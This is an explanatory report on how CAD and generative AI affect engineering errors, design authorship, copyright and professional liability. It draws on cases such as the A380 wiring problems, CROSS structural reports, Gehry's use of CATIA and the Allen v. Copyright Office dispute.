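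The best-known explanation is that the German engineers kept using version 4 of the CAD program CATIA after others moved to version 5. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) gives this account and describes the older version as two-dimensional. Tom Williams, Airbus's head of production, told the newspaper that the Germans had added their work to the shared 3D model (the "digital mock-up") in ways that distorted it.

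But Streiff listed CATIA version 4 among the proven tools Airbus was going to install to fix the problem, so an old version of one program can hardly be the whole explanation. It seems more likely that the sites' tools and methods did not work together, whichever version each site had.

Some wires would have been too short even if every file had been compatible. AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006) reports Williams's explanation that bends shorten aluminium wires more than copper ones, and that the models had not properly accounted for this. A cable running the length of the aircraft could be half a metre too short. Workers also found walls where the mock-up showed open space.

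Airbus could probably have found both problems by testing one difficult bundle early. Each site would have passed the design through its own software, and then workers would have built the bundle and fitted it into a full-size section of fuselage. They would have noticed a wrong route when a bracket was in the wrong place, and the mistake about aluminium when a cable was too short to reach.

Management made the damage worse. Airbus had identified bottlenecks in the wiring by spring 2005 but played down the problem, and Streiff complained of a culture "where truth was not brought to light". The delays reached two years, and the parent company expected to lose $6.1 billion of operating profit over four years. Streiff said the aircraft were safe.

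For its next large aircraft, the A350, Airbus put its engineers and suppliers on one shared platform, with up to 4,000 people connected each day. This account comes from Dassault Systèmes, which makes CATIA and sold Airbus the platform, so it is not a neutral source on how well the platform worked.

### What engineers report in confidence

Hartford and Sleipner were extreme cases, but engineers still find similar mistakes in ordinary buildings. The British scheme CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) lets them report safety problems in confidence and publishes the reports anonymously. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes several recent reports about computer modelling. CROSS has published more than 1,000 reports in twenty years, and poor checking is a recurring theme. Because people choose what to report, we can't estimate from these reports how often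 software leads to a dangerous design.

Building Engineer's *Cross Report* reprints the case of a large house with a block wall standing on a concrete floor slab. The designer modelled the wall as concrete to save time, so the software treated it as a very stiff beam, as deep as the wall was tall, that helped the slab carry the load. A beam's stiffness rises with the cube of its depth, so a wall 2.5 metres tall would seem 1,000 times as stiff as a slab of the same width 0.25 metres thick.

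The builders therefore gave the slab only about half the steel it needed. The mistake became clear when the wall cracked, and the owner needed a heavy steel beam underneath. Checking the slab's results alone might not have revealed the mistake, because they followed correctly from the model. But the model also showed stresses in the wall that blockwork could not have withstood, and nobody looked at them.

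Another engineer found much the same error in a model of a whole building. In Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, CROSS's experts recommend including such walls only as weights, which they say is usually safer. They also suggest that software marketers may be tempted to exaggerate what a single model can do.

A third case shows how a long printout can hide a simple mistake. Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228* describes 1.2-metre-high garden retaining walls designed by someone who had no engineering qualification but produced more than 40 pages of computer output. A chartered engineer checked the design and found that the walls could overturn.

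This kind of rough check takes only a few lines. The soil's overturning moment on each metre of wall is about *Kγh*³/6, where *h* is the wall's height, *γ* is the soil's weight per cubic metre, and *K* is about one-third for ordinary sand or gravel. If the soil weighs 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre and the wall is 1.2 metres high, the moment is about 1.7 kilonewton-metres. The weight of a plain brick wall 215 millimetres thick can resist only about 0.6 kilonewton-metres, so the wall would need a proper base or some other support. Because the height is cubed, going from 1.1 to 1.2 metres increases the moment by 30 percent.

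Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1298*, about a case of stolen calculations, warns that a designer who copies an earlier design probably has not considered its hidden assumptions and may spread its errors. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1301* describes engineers who entered results for slabs carrying columns into spreadsheets meant only for evenly loaded slabs.

Sometimes the software itself is wrong. CROSS (2026) reports that an engineer found incorrect data for a steel section in an analysis program's database, and CROSS (2025) warns that outdated programs may give unsafe results. Such errors can affect every firm that uses the program, but once someone finds one, the supplier can correct it for all of them.

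The advice from these cases is mostly traditional. Livesey says the project with the cracked wall lacked a check of the model, basic hand calculations, an independent review, and a look at the final drawings by someone experienced. CROSS has long supported third-party checks for important structures.

### How AI gets designs wrong

Generative AI can make all six kinds of error, as well as some that CAD did not, such as inventing facts. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*, guidance with text from June 2025, warns that language models may produce formulas that don't exist and cite clauses that are not in the design code. An engineer might reasonably assume that a precise clause number came from somebody who had read the clause.

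AI can also produce shapes that nobody could sensibly build or use, such as the narrow rooms in some generated flats. CAD allowed impossible shapes too, but a person had to draw them.

Changes between versions create extra work for the checker. Suppose a client's request affects two sheets in a set of 40 construction drawings. With CAD, the checker can usually concentrate on those two. If an AI tool regenerates the whole set, any sheet may have changed, so the checker has to review all 40. Software that compares files can find the differences much faster, but somebody still has to decide whether each one matters.

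AI's errors vary from run to run, so one correct result is weaker evidence of reliability than it was with analysis software. An AI agent might solve a test beam correctly on one run and misread the units on the next.

The Institution's advice that engineers never let language models perform calculations is probably too strict now. Its list of the models' weaknesses came from GPT-4 and was then checked by engineers at the Institution, and the newer agents that Jiang and colleagues tested came fairly close to engineers on analysis tasks. But better arithmetic would not have prevented the Hartford roof collapse, because the engineers had left the bracing out of the computer model of the roof. An AI agent that builds such a model could leave out something equally important.

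Wrong results from AI can also look as finished as the 40-page printout. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, for example, placeholder weather data passed the format checks.

### Do reviewers catch AI's mistakes?

Many sources warn about AI errors in engineering, but few measure them. *An ethical framework for AI in structural engineering* (Wala, 2025) lists reliance on unverified or invented output among the early risks. Researchers for the ACEC Research Institute, which works with American engineering firms, interviewed 21 industry leaders and concluded that the greatest risks came from how firms organise their work, not from the technology, according to Construction Defect Journal's *ACEC Research Institute Report* (2026). Both sources fit the history of CAD, but neither counts how many AI errors engineers have caught or missed.

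The closest evidence in this report is that working with AI did not make the junior patent lawyers or the programmers better, on average, at finding mistakes. Experienced engineers might do much better, although those at Hartford explained away a sag twice as large as predicted.

Mankodiya and colleagues' agents were also unreliable at reviewing drawings, partly because they reported problems that didn't exist. Human reviewers already sort through many false alarms from clash detection, and if AI adds more, they may stop reading the warnings carefully.

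A useful trial would plant known errors in a set of AI-made drawings and calculations, give the set to working engineers with a normal deadline, and count how many of the errors they found. It should also include human-made drawings with the same errors, since reviewers miss some errors in human work too.

### Which of the old checks still work?

A hand calculation works as well on AI output as on any other design, because it tests the result regardless of how it was produced. The water pressure on a tricell wall is the same whoever designed the wall. Clash detection also still works, because a duct that passes through a beam is in the wrong place whether a person or an AI put it there.

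Testing a tool once and then trusting it no longer works well. Engineers can run the same request several times and compare the answers, which reveals an error when the answers differ but misses any mistake they all share. A better method is to have AI write an ordinary program that people can test before relying on it, as Anand and colleagues did for building codes.

Checking still works if it is really independent. British rules for major roads divide checks into categories, and the stricter categories require different people, methods and tools. The Institution of Structural Engineers applies this principle to AI by asking designers to record which language model they used, so that the checker can avoid it. This can be difficult because many firms' own AI tools run on the same few commercial models under different names.

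Suppose a design contains 100 errors and the designer's AI tool finds 80 of them. A checker who finds 80 percent of the remaining 20 leaves 4. If the checker relies on the same model and it misses the same errors, all 20 could reach the site. Sleipner's engineers also lacked an independent check, because they used the software's results to choose what to check by hand.

The Institution also wants a qualified person to do the final check and accept responsibility for it. For simple work, it lets designers use AI to look for omissions in their own reasoning, but strongly discourages firms from replacing the human checker.

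People on site can also notice problems that everybody in the office has missed, but this helps only if somebody listens to them. Martin and Delatte cite a 1978 newspaper story suggesting that Hartford's ironworkers had seen the frame bending and vowed never to enter the finished building.

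## Did CAD change who counts as the author of a design?

CAD changed who did the work on a building much more than it changed who got the credit. The architectural historian Mario Carpo argues that digital files undermine the idea of a single author, because other people can alter them so easily. But Frank Gehry, the architect best known for using CAD, became more famous with it, while few people know the names of the specialists who ran his software. (Copyright and legal liability follow their own rules, so "author" here means the person who gets credit for thinking up the design.)

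### The author of a drawing

In the Middle Ages, craftsmen worked out much of a building's design as they built it. Carpo (2013), in *Craftsman to Draftsman*, traces the modern architect to a treatise that Leon Battista Alberti wrote around 1452. Alberti wanted architects to design the whole building in scaled drawings and builders to follow them exactly. The building would then be an identical copy of the design, and the architect would be its author despite not having built it.

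If a mason adds a moulding that isn't in the drawings, the building no longer matches the design, and by Alberti's logic the architect is no longer its author. Builders in Alberti's time would not work from an absent architect's drawings, and his idea took centuries to become the basis of the profession.

Carpo also explains the main problem with it, that no drawing can record everything. The philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed this in the 1960s when he compared architecture with music. A score lets an orchestra play a symphony after the composer has died, but a modern building involves too many choices for any set of drawings to cover. Mies van der Rohe managed to control nearly every detail of the Seagram Building in New York, but most architects have to keep arguing with builders about door knobs and window glass until the job ends. Architects were therefore sharing decisions with others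 long before they had computers.

### From one design to a family of designs

Carpo (2011), in *The Alphabet and the Algorithm*, argues that digital technology brings Alberti's way of building to an end, because everything digital can vary. Suppose a furniture designer writes a parametric script for a bookcase. The customer can choose any width from 60 to 120 centimetres and any height from 100 to 200, in one-centimetre steps, and between three and six shelves. That gives 61 × 101 × 4 = 24,644 possible bookcases. The designer wrote the rule but has probably never seen the version the customer chose, so it's no longer obvious whether the designer or the customer designed it.

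This much variety used to be expensive to manufacture. If a mould for a wall panel costs $10,000 and each panel costs another $50, a single panel costs $10,050, but 1,000 identical ones cost only $60 each. Most computer-controlled machines need no mould, so they can make 1,000 different panels for about the same price as 1,000 identical ones. *Frank Gehry and Permasteelisa* (Carpo, 2024) describes a New York tower by Gehry whose folded walls have about 11,000 metal panels. Each shape appears no more than five times on average, so there are at least 2,200 different shapes. Variety still adds to the cost of a building, however, because irregular panels are expensive to install.

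Digital files also let many people work on one design. In *Authoring in the Digital Age*, Carpo compares this to how an old-fashioned shoemaker settled the details of each pair with the customer. When he finished his book in 2009, he hoped that architects would share authorship in a similar way. He pointed out that medieval builders had built cathedrals that had no single author. Little more than a year later he was less hopeful, and expected design by committee and "a playground of corporate interests".

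Carpo's theory describes what digital files make possible more accurately than it describes what most architects have done with them. Someone can still be the author of a whole family of bookcases by writing the rule and setting its limits. Architects also rarely hand over a family of buildings. They try out many versions, choose one, issue drawings of it and expect the builder to follow them, much as Alberti expected of his builders.

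Carpo himself notes that designers showed little interest in giving up authorship. In 2004 and 2005 Bernard Cache designed tables that customers had to help design, but nothing in architecture grew the way Wikipedia did. BIM comes closest, and Harvard Design Magazine's *The End of the Digital* suggests that it could redefine authorship among designers, contractors and clients, but adds that only invited technical specialists take part. A very complete BIM model might bring Alberti's ideal closer, since it would leave the builder with fewer choices.

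### What CAD's inventors expected

CAD's developers did not expect it to threaten the designer's position. In *An Outline of the Requirements for a Computer-Aided Design System*, a 1963 MIT paper, Coons imagined a designer sketching on a screen and ordering a "computer slave" to turn the sketch into a perfect drawing. He thought a few engineers did the creative work and many drafters and technicians did the rest. He wrote that a detail draftsman "does nothing creative whatever". At General Motors, Jacks (1966) hoped the DAC system would take over some of the designer's burden and leave more time for creative work.

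In a 1966 talk, Coons promised artists "the perfect slaves" to deal with materials while they concentrated on creating. Cardoso (2009), in *Generative Craft*, points out that this repeats Alberti's division between people who think and people who make. Cardoso objects that design also develops through working with tools and materials. If so, a machine that takes over the "dirty work" also does part of the designing.

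Ullman and colleagues' recordings of engineers at work give Cardoso some support, because most of the marks the engineers made with drawing instruments added something new to the design. But those engineers were designing, so Coons could still have been right about drafters who only traced outlines and added dimensions.

Coons also wrote that tools greatly influence the form of what people produce with them. He hoped that a designer might one day call up last year's car on the screen and quickly turn it into the new model, but he did not discuss how much of the new car would be the designer's own work.

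### Gehry's models and Rick Smith's computer

In 1991, Gehry's office began using CATIA, an aircraft maker's CAD program, for a giant metal fish on the Barcelona waterfront. Gehry's partner James Glymph was looking for people who could help with Gehry's unusual shapes. According to Metropolis' *Rick Smith Joins Frank Gehry*, Glymph's phone calls led him to Rick Smith, a CATIA specialist at IBM.

Lynn and Smith recount in *A Fish Is Kind of Aerodynamic* that when Smith arrived, Gehry's staff were making drawings of a curved concert hall by shining a light at the physical model and tracing its shadow on frosted glass. Smith instead recorded points on the model's surface with a digitising arm and built a computer model from them. Gehry, who hated looking at screens, then compared the two models to check that Smith had captured his shapes.

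This use of CATIA strengthened Gehry's authorship. Alberti had wanted the architect's design to reach the builder unchanged, and the software made that far more practical for a curved building. It also gave the office more control over its engineers, who often had no 3D software. The office sent them a structural scheme, and they analysed it and suggested changes. Greg Lynn, the architect who interviewed Smith, thinks engineers elsewhere got 3D software first and gained control through it.

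In the Lewis House, a later project, it is harder to tell the designer from the operator. Its shapes were so complicated, and 3D prints so expensive, that Gehry had to accept working from the screen. Philip Johnson, another architect on the project, sat down with Smith and tried different ways of making a pear collide with a cube. Smith says "the two of us" worked on this idea.

Other firms contributed too. Smith spent three weeks in Italy introducing CATIA to Permasteelisa, which worked on the fish and has since built ten of Gehry's best-known designs. Carpo says nothing is known about the relationship between the two firms, although people have told the story of Gehry and CATIA many times. Whyte (2011) cites Boland and colleagues, who argued that 3D tools on a Gehry project led to waves of innovation across the firms involved.

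The official credit was much simpler. AECbytes' *Technology at Work at Gehry Partners*, a 2004 case study, puts the firm's staff at 140 and describes every project as designed "personally and directly by Frank Gehry". That could be true of the overall shape and still leave out thousands of decisions by other people. Secrecy probably also helped keep the credit simple, since Gehry told Smith not to talk about a method that the office considered its own. Smith's account dates from about 20 years later and naturally emphasizes his own work, but he doesn't claim to have invented Gehry's shapes.

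### Isozaki's two sets of pictures

Arata Isozaki gave up more control than Gehry, though only over pictures. For the 1986 Tokyo City Hall competition, his office produced fourteen carefully layered silkscreen prints. It also submitted computer images in a completely different style. Allen explains in *Arata Isozaki and the Invisible Technicians* that a Tokyo computer services firm made these images with a program called GDS. The Glasgow bureau in Trushell's study apparently used the same program.

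The software and printers determined much of how these pictures look. They contain no people, because there were no libraries of 3D figures to add, and most of Tokyo is missing. Photographs of the screen have a black background, while the ink-jet prints have an olive green one. A museum curator later struggled to find out which colours the jury had seen.

Allen concludes that we should think of the technicians who wrote such software as co-authors of the architecture. That seems too generous to people who wrote a general drawing program and had never heard of Isozaki's towers. The staff of the services firm have a better claim, but only to the pictures. Isozaki still decided whether to submit them, and most publications about the project left them out.

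### Invisible work is older than CAD

In *The Death of the Genius*, an interview with Shafaieh (2019), Allen argues more broadly that people still imagine a genius has the idea and others merely draw it, when most of the design decisions may come from lower down. Architects who use computers can in turn hide the programmers below them. His example is the Hajj Terminal in Saudi Arabia (1981), by Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, which looks exactly like the output of software an engineer wrote in the 1970s.

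The resemblance doesn't prove that the program shaped the terminal. Its roof is made of stretched fabric tents, and fabric under tension can hold only certain shapes. A program that calculates those shapes correctly will produce something like the finished roof, whoever had the idea for it.

The problem of missing credit predates CAD, since the public seldom heard about drafters. CAD mostly added modellers and programmers to the people who go uncredited. *Women's Work*, an essay on how architects attribute designs, argues that the usual conventions left out women in particular, because they often worked as co-authors and collaborators. It proposes keeping a digital record of who did what on each project.

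CAD and BIM make such a record easier to keep, because software can log every change. But the number of edits someone makes is a poor measure of how many ideas they contributed. A modeller might need 500 edits to carry out a partner's one remark that the entrance should face the park. In making those edits, the modeller might also solve the problem that had made a park entrance impossible.

### How software affects the shape of buildings

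Software can influence a design without anyone deciding that it should. The Edinburgh architects Trushell studied, whose system could not draw skewed grids, feared they might reject good round or angled plans for that reason alone. Some operators got around the limits by "lying" to the computer about what they were drawing. Even the Glasgow users, who felt freer with their system, expected that a 3D program they were considering would restrict them. Trushell recorded how people felt and did not compare the buildings they designed before and after CAD, so we can't tell whether Edinburgh's designs became squarer.

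In the early 1990s, cheap programs gave architects smooth curves called splines, which car and aircraft makers had been using for years. Streamlined buildings became so common that many people saw curves as the natural style of digital design. The mathematics shows how much of such a curve comes from the software. One of the simplest kinds, named after the Renault engineer Pierre Bézier, depends on three points:

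*B*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)²*P*₀ + 2*t*(1 − *t*)*P*₁ + *t*²*P*₂

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from *P*₀ to *P*₂ and bends towards *P*₁. If the ends are on the ground and *P*₁ is 4 metres above their midpoint, the curve rises to 2 metres. Moving *P*₁ up to 8 metres raises the curve's peak to 4 metres. The designer decides where the curve goes by placing the points, and the formula makes it smooth.

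CATIA builds on Bézier's work, yet nobody calls him an author of Gehry's Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao. Gehry had made fish sculptures before he had CATIA, and his office looked for software that could handle one. Architects still chose the curves, though the software made curved buildings practical and probably led some architects to design them who would otherwise have drawn straight walls.

### When a model proposes the shape

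A generative model can place the points as well. Carpo (2025), in *The Imitation Machine*, calls this automated imitation. The model produces new images that resemble a collection of existing ones but match none of them exactly. He writes that many offices have already trained systems to imitate their own styles, mainly for marketing pictures. His claim that users can change the results only by changing the collection is too strong, because designers also steer these tools with written requests and sketches.

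In *The Rise and Fall of the Author*, Varnelis (2025) notes that Greek and Roman writers openly imitated admired models and competed with them, and argues that AI mainly threatens an illusion about human originality. ArchDaily's opinion piece *Beyond the Image* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that AI's results have no clear author and lack the depth of a design language developed over time.

Varnelis is right that borrowing is normal, but someone who uses an image generator usually can't tell whose buildings contributed to the result. An architect who takes an idea for a roof directly from another building usually knows which building it was, and can give credit or change the roof. Gehry could also compare Smith's computer model with his own physical model, whereas an architect who has typed one sentence into an image generator has no original to compare the picture with and can only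 decide whether to accept it.

AI adds another group of uncredited contributors. Architects who corrected earlier proposals from FLOORA, Autodesk's layout model, contributed to the plans it now produces. They have a stronger claim to credit than the programmers behind Isozaki's pictures, because they contributed decisions about buildings and not just drawing commands. A practice that uses one of the plans will probably never learn their names.

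Sometimes a useful idea comes from AI rather than from anyone on the project. In one of Jiang and colleagues' engineering jobs, AI agents found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer had missed. The engineer deserves credit for defining the problem well and checking the answer, but not for that idea.

Starting with one's own sketch doesn't guarantee authorship either. In Islas Munoz and colleagues' experiment, three of the six people who sketched a car before using AI ended up with a design whose features came mostly from the AI. These three might still have felt that the cars were theirs. To test this, researchers could ask designers which features were their own ideas, then compare the answers with saved versions of the design.

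The five participants in Schneider and colleagues' study expected AI to lower respect for architects, but they were architects and students, so their expectations don't measure public opinion. A better test would show the same building to two large, randomly assigned groups and tell only one group that AI had helped to design it. A difference in their ratings would then show the effect of the label rather than the design.

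AI could also make buildings more alike, even if each architect is happy with the result. Suppose ten types of roof are equally common, so two buildings picked at random have the same type 10 percent of the time. If half the architects then accept the type that a popular model suggests most often, while the rest choose as before, that type's share rises to 55 percent and each of the others falls to 5 percent. The chance of a match becomes 0.55² + 9 × 0.05², or about 33 percent.

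Whether AI makes buildings look alike depends on how often architects accept its first suggestion and how much its suggestions vary. Offices that train AI on their own work might avoid looking like their competitors but could end up repeating themselves. Researchers would have to compare many finished designs from many offices to detect either kind of similarity, because a single AI-assisted building can look original even when hundreds of others have the same roof design.

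## Who owns a design made with software, and who answers for it?

Credit, ownership and liability for the same design can go to different people. Suppose an employee of an architecture firm plans the clinic extension. A magazine may credit the firm's founder. In the United States the firm normally owns the copyright, because the law treats an employer as the author of what its staff produce in their jobs. If a wall cracks, the clinic will probably sue the firm, and the state licensing board may discipline the architect who sealed the drawings.

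CAD changed almost nothing about who owns a design or who is liable for it. Generative AI weakens the firm's claim to own the design but leaves the firm just as liable, so an architect may be responsible for a plan that anyone can legally copy.

### Why CAD left copyright alone

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. "A clinic with four consulting rooms along a corridor" is an idea, so the law protects only a specific arrangement of those rooms, and only if somebody made creative choices in arranging them. An architect who draws the arrangement with a mouse chooses where the walls go, just as one who uses a pencil does.

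In 1884, long before CAD, the US Supreme Court decided that a photographer could be the author of a portrait even though a camera made the image. The photographer qualified because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a case about AI art.

The U.S. Copyright Office noticed as early as 1965 that computers raised "difficult questions of authorship", according to *U.S. Copyright Office Doubles Down on What Is Copyrightable*. The main question was whether the computer was only helping a person, as it clearly was with CAD, or had produced the creative parts of the work itself.

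An author doesn't have to operate the machine. The Office's brief describes a man who assembled maps and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them. An appeals court held that he could be the author, because the printer had not changed the substance of his work. The court added that the helper's work must be "rote or mechanical transcription". Copying an architect's sketch into CAD fits that description if the drafter makes no design decisions.

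The person who builds the computer model has a weaker claim. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), Meshwerks had measured Toyota's cars and made detailed 3D models of them for advertising. The court accepted that this took skill, but ruled that the models had no copyright because they only reproduced shapes that Toyota had designed. By that reasoning, Rick Smith would probably have gained no rights in Gehry's shapes by measuring them accurately, however difficult the job was.

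### AI images in the American courts

The U.S. Copyright Office asked the public about AI in 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments. It addressed ownership in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). According to the announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), AI output can have copyright only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. This can happen when a person's own work is still visible in the output.

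A person can also earn copyright by changing the output enough. But *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the US Copyright Office's conclusion that "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" given the technology then available. The Office reasoned that prompts mostly convey ideas, which copyright does not protect.

Two court cases have tested this position. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that he said his system, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that an author must be human. It pointed out that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, rules that make no sense for a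 machine.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. The ruling therefore stands, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in another case. Architects can learn little from Thaler's case, because he claimed no creative role and an architect would nearly always claim one.

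The other case is closer to design practice. In 2022 Jason Allen (not the historian who wrote about Isozaki) made a picture with the image generator Midjourney, and it won first place in a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair. He entered prompts at least 624 times, picked one of the results, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. He refused, and sued in September 2024.

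The Office compares Allen to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. Its best evidence is that a single Midjourney prompt, for a "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve pitchers with different shapes, shades of green and eyes. The prompt was the same each time, so it can't explain the differences. The Office also argues that Allen's 624 attempts prove effort but don't make him the author. *Meshwerks* helps the Office on this point because it comes from the appeals court above the one hearing Allen's case.

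Allen replies that photographers also depend on luck and still get copyright. The Copyright Office answers that photographers own only the parts of their pictures that reflect their own choices.

The owl example is convincing for a three-word prompt, but less so for a long, detailed one. The Office could not check how closely Allen's picture followed his prompts, because he would not disclose them, saying that this could be like explaining a magic trick. The Office's brief says that the case doesn't concern models from early 2025 onwards, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. So even if the Office wins, the ruling may not cover an architect who asks for one change at a time and keeps the rest of the plan.

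The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Allen was still waiting for one on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

### Britain protects some works with no human author

Unlike American law, Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows copyright in a work that a computer generates without a human author. The copyright lasts for 50 years after the year in which the work was made, and the law treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for it as the author.

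The author could be the architect who wrote the prompt or the company that trained the model. The closest precedent favours the company. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court ruled that the player was not the author of the pictures on the screen. The game's designer had drawn the parts and written the rules for combining them. But a court might well decide differently for an architect who describes a clinic in detail, because the architect contributes more to the result than a player who lines up a shot.

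AI suppliers often avoid the question by giving users whatever rights exist in the output. The rule may not last, since the British government opened a consultation in December 2024 that included the option of abolishing it.

### One floor plan, made three ways

Suppose an architect could produce the same plan for the clinic extension in any of three ways. The table gives the most likely copyright result for each, though no court has decided such a case.

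| How the architect makes the plan | Copyright in the United States | Copyright in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Draws it in CAD | Covers the original parts of the layout | Covers the original parts of the layout |
| Accepts a plan that AI generated from a short prompt | Probably none | Possibly 50 years, but the owner is uncertain |
| Generates a plan with AI and then reworks it | Covers the architect's own creative changes | Covers those changes, and possibly the rest for 50 years |

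The architect could apply the Office's owl test to the plan that came straight from the prompt by running that prompt twelve times. If "four consulting rooms and an accessible toilet" gives twelve different layouts, the layout comes from the model. If the architect specifies the position and size of every room, all twelve plans should look much the same, and the model's role is close to that of the printer of the maps. Nobody has settled how detailed a prompt has to be before that is true.

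A rough sketch may not be enough to make someone an author of the finished design. The Office cites *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, in which a builder gave an independent contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings. The court held that this did not make him an author of those drawings. But if an architect gives an AI model a careful plan, any original arrangement that remains visible in the output is still the architect's.

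Copyright protection for the reworked plan depends on what the architect changed. If the architect redesigns the waiting area and the corridor but keeps the AI's four consulting rooms, a rival could probably copy the consulting rooms but not the new waiting area. Widening a door to meet the building code would add little protection, because the code required the change. Small corrections might add less protection than rearranging the rooms, even if they took much longer.

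Ownership matters most when somebody wants to reuse the plan. The architect's contract can require the clinic to pay a second fee if it builds the same extension elsewhere, even if the plan has no copyright. But the contract doesn't bind a stranger who finds the plan online.

A firm may also have to pay damages for a design it does not own if an AI model reproduces another architect's layout from its training data and the design infringes that architect's copyright. The AIA therefore advises firms not to use AI to imitate another firm's distinctive style, and to record what people contributed so that the firms can defend a claim to authorship.

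### What a seal means

Liability follows a different rule. In the United States, a licensed architect or engineer puts a seal, a stamp with a name and licence number, on drawings submitted to the authorities for approval. The seal shows the public who takes professional responsibility for the work, not who thought of the design or drew it.

Rule 4.102 of the AIA's code of ethics forbids members to seal work without responsible control over it, which the rule defines as the amount of knowledge and supervision that the professional standard of care ordinarily requires. An architect can therefore seal a drafter's work after properly supervising it, but not a stranger's finished drawings after a quick look.

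This rule suited CAD well. In Case 90-6 (1990), the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered whether engineers could seal drawings made on a CAD system. It decided that they could, including drawings that others had prepared under their direction and control. The engineer had to know the same things whether or not the drawings were made with CAD.

Digital files created a problem for the engineer's seal. Anybody could scan a stamp and paste it onto another drawing, or change a CAD file after the engineer had approved it. The model rules of NCEES, the council of American engineering licensing boards, therefore require a digital signature to be unique to the engineer, under the engineer's sole control and possible to verify. Any change to the document must also invalidate the signature.

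To meet the last condition, the signing software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key that only the engineer should have. If somebody later changes a door from 900 to 800 millimetres, the file's hash will no longer match the signed one.

A digital signature can show that the drawing has not changed since the engineer signed it, but not that the engineer understood it. With AI, the engineer's understanding is the harder of the two to establish.

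In Case 24-02, the NSPE's board considered an engineer who had used AI to help write a report and produce design drawings. The engineer had checked the drawings only briefly, and they contained misaligned dimensions and left out required safety features. The board did not object to the use of AI in itself, but found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible control of the work, which engineers call "responsible charge".

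The AIA takes much the same position on architects. Its code doesn't mention AI, but the AIA argues that the code's existing duties still apply and that AI makes them harder to meet. An architect must be able to explain and defend the decisions in the work.

So approving a plan can make someone liable for it without giving them ownership of it. The builder in *M.G.B. Homes* did not become the author of the finished drawings by approving them, and neither does an architect who seals an AI-generated plan. But sealing the plan does make the architect responsible for it. In the example of the three plans, the architect would be equally answerable for all of them.

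### The bureau that only drafted

Britain has no equivalent seal for architects, so responsibility there depends more on contracts and the law of negligence. The Glasgow drawing bureau in Trushell's study used its contracts to refuse liability for the design when it did only the drafting.

In principle, the division between design and drafting is simple. If an architect's sketch shows a door 750 millimetres wide and the door needs to be 900, the architect has made a design error. If the sketch shows 900 and the bureau types 750, the bureau has made a drafting error. But if the sketch gives no width, whoever chooses one is making a design decision.

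So it mattered that the bureau insisted on complete information and charged for waiting. These rules protected its time and also kept its staff from having to make design decisions by default.

In practice, poor information from clients drew the bureau's operators into design. Trushell's description of an architect's duties shows why this was likely. After the client accepts the overall design, the architect still has to design every component in detail while preparing the drawings for the builder. A bureau that takes over those drawings therefore starts work when many design decisions remain.

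### Does the division hold when AI makes the choices?

With AI, the supplier of the model takes the bureau's place. Its terms usually require the user to check the output, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about what the customer has paid. If a firm pays $2,000 a year for an AI tool and a mistake costs $300,000 to repair, the firm might recover less than 1 percent of the loss from the supplier.

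CAD suppliers also limited their liability, but that was easier to defend because the architect had chosen the door width, which an AI model now often sets. When the Glasgow bureau lacked a dimension, it could stop and wait for an answer, whereas a model usually fills one in. Midjourney tells users in its instructions, which the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, that "anything you leave out will be randomized". A model for floor plans may fill in dimensions more sensibly, but the architect may still not notice that there was a choice to make.

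Like the bureau, an AI supplier can refuse liability for the design and leave the architect answerable to the client. But the bureau's terms were reasonable because the architect had made the design decisions, whereas an AI supplier's terms make the architect liable for decisions the AI made.

There are good reasons to keep the architect liable anyway. The architect knows the site, the client and the local rules, and decides whether to use the AI's plan at all. An injured patient also needs somebody to sue, and an AI model has no money or licence to lose. If suppliers carried all the risk, architects would have less reason to check the output.

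This argument's weakness is that it assumes the architect can find the choices the model made. A tool could help by listing every dimension the user had not specified, so that the architect could approve each one deliberately. If a tool leaves them unmarked in a finished drawing, making the architect liable may punish people for mistakes they had little chance of catching. A supplier that sells such a tool for construction drawings ought to accept some of the liability, just as a bureau would if it started choosing door widths.

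### Contracts and insurance

Clients have started to write their own rules on AI into contracts. AIA reports that these clauses are most common in federal, institutional, healthcare and large corporate contracts, and are spreading to smaller ones. Some ban AI-generated work, require the architect to disclose any use of AI, or forbid anyone to train models on project data. Others let the client audit the architect's records, or make the architect cover losses that AI-generated content causes.

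An architect who signs such a contract has to put matching terms in the contracts with engineers, specification writers and the people who make the renderings. Otherwise an engineer could unknowingly break a ban on AI and put the architect in breach. The architect can pass these terms on to an engineer fairly easily, but a small practice has little hope of persuading a large AI company to change its standard terms.

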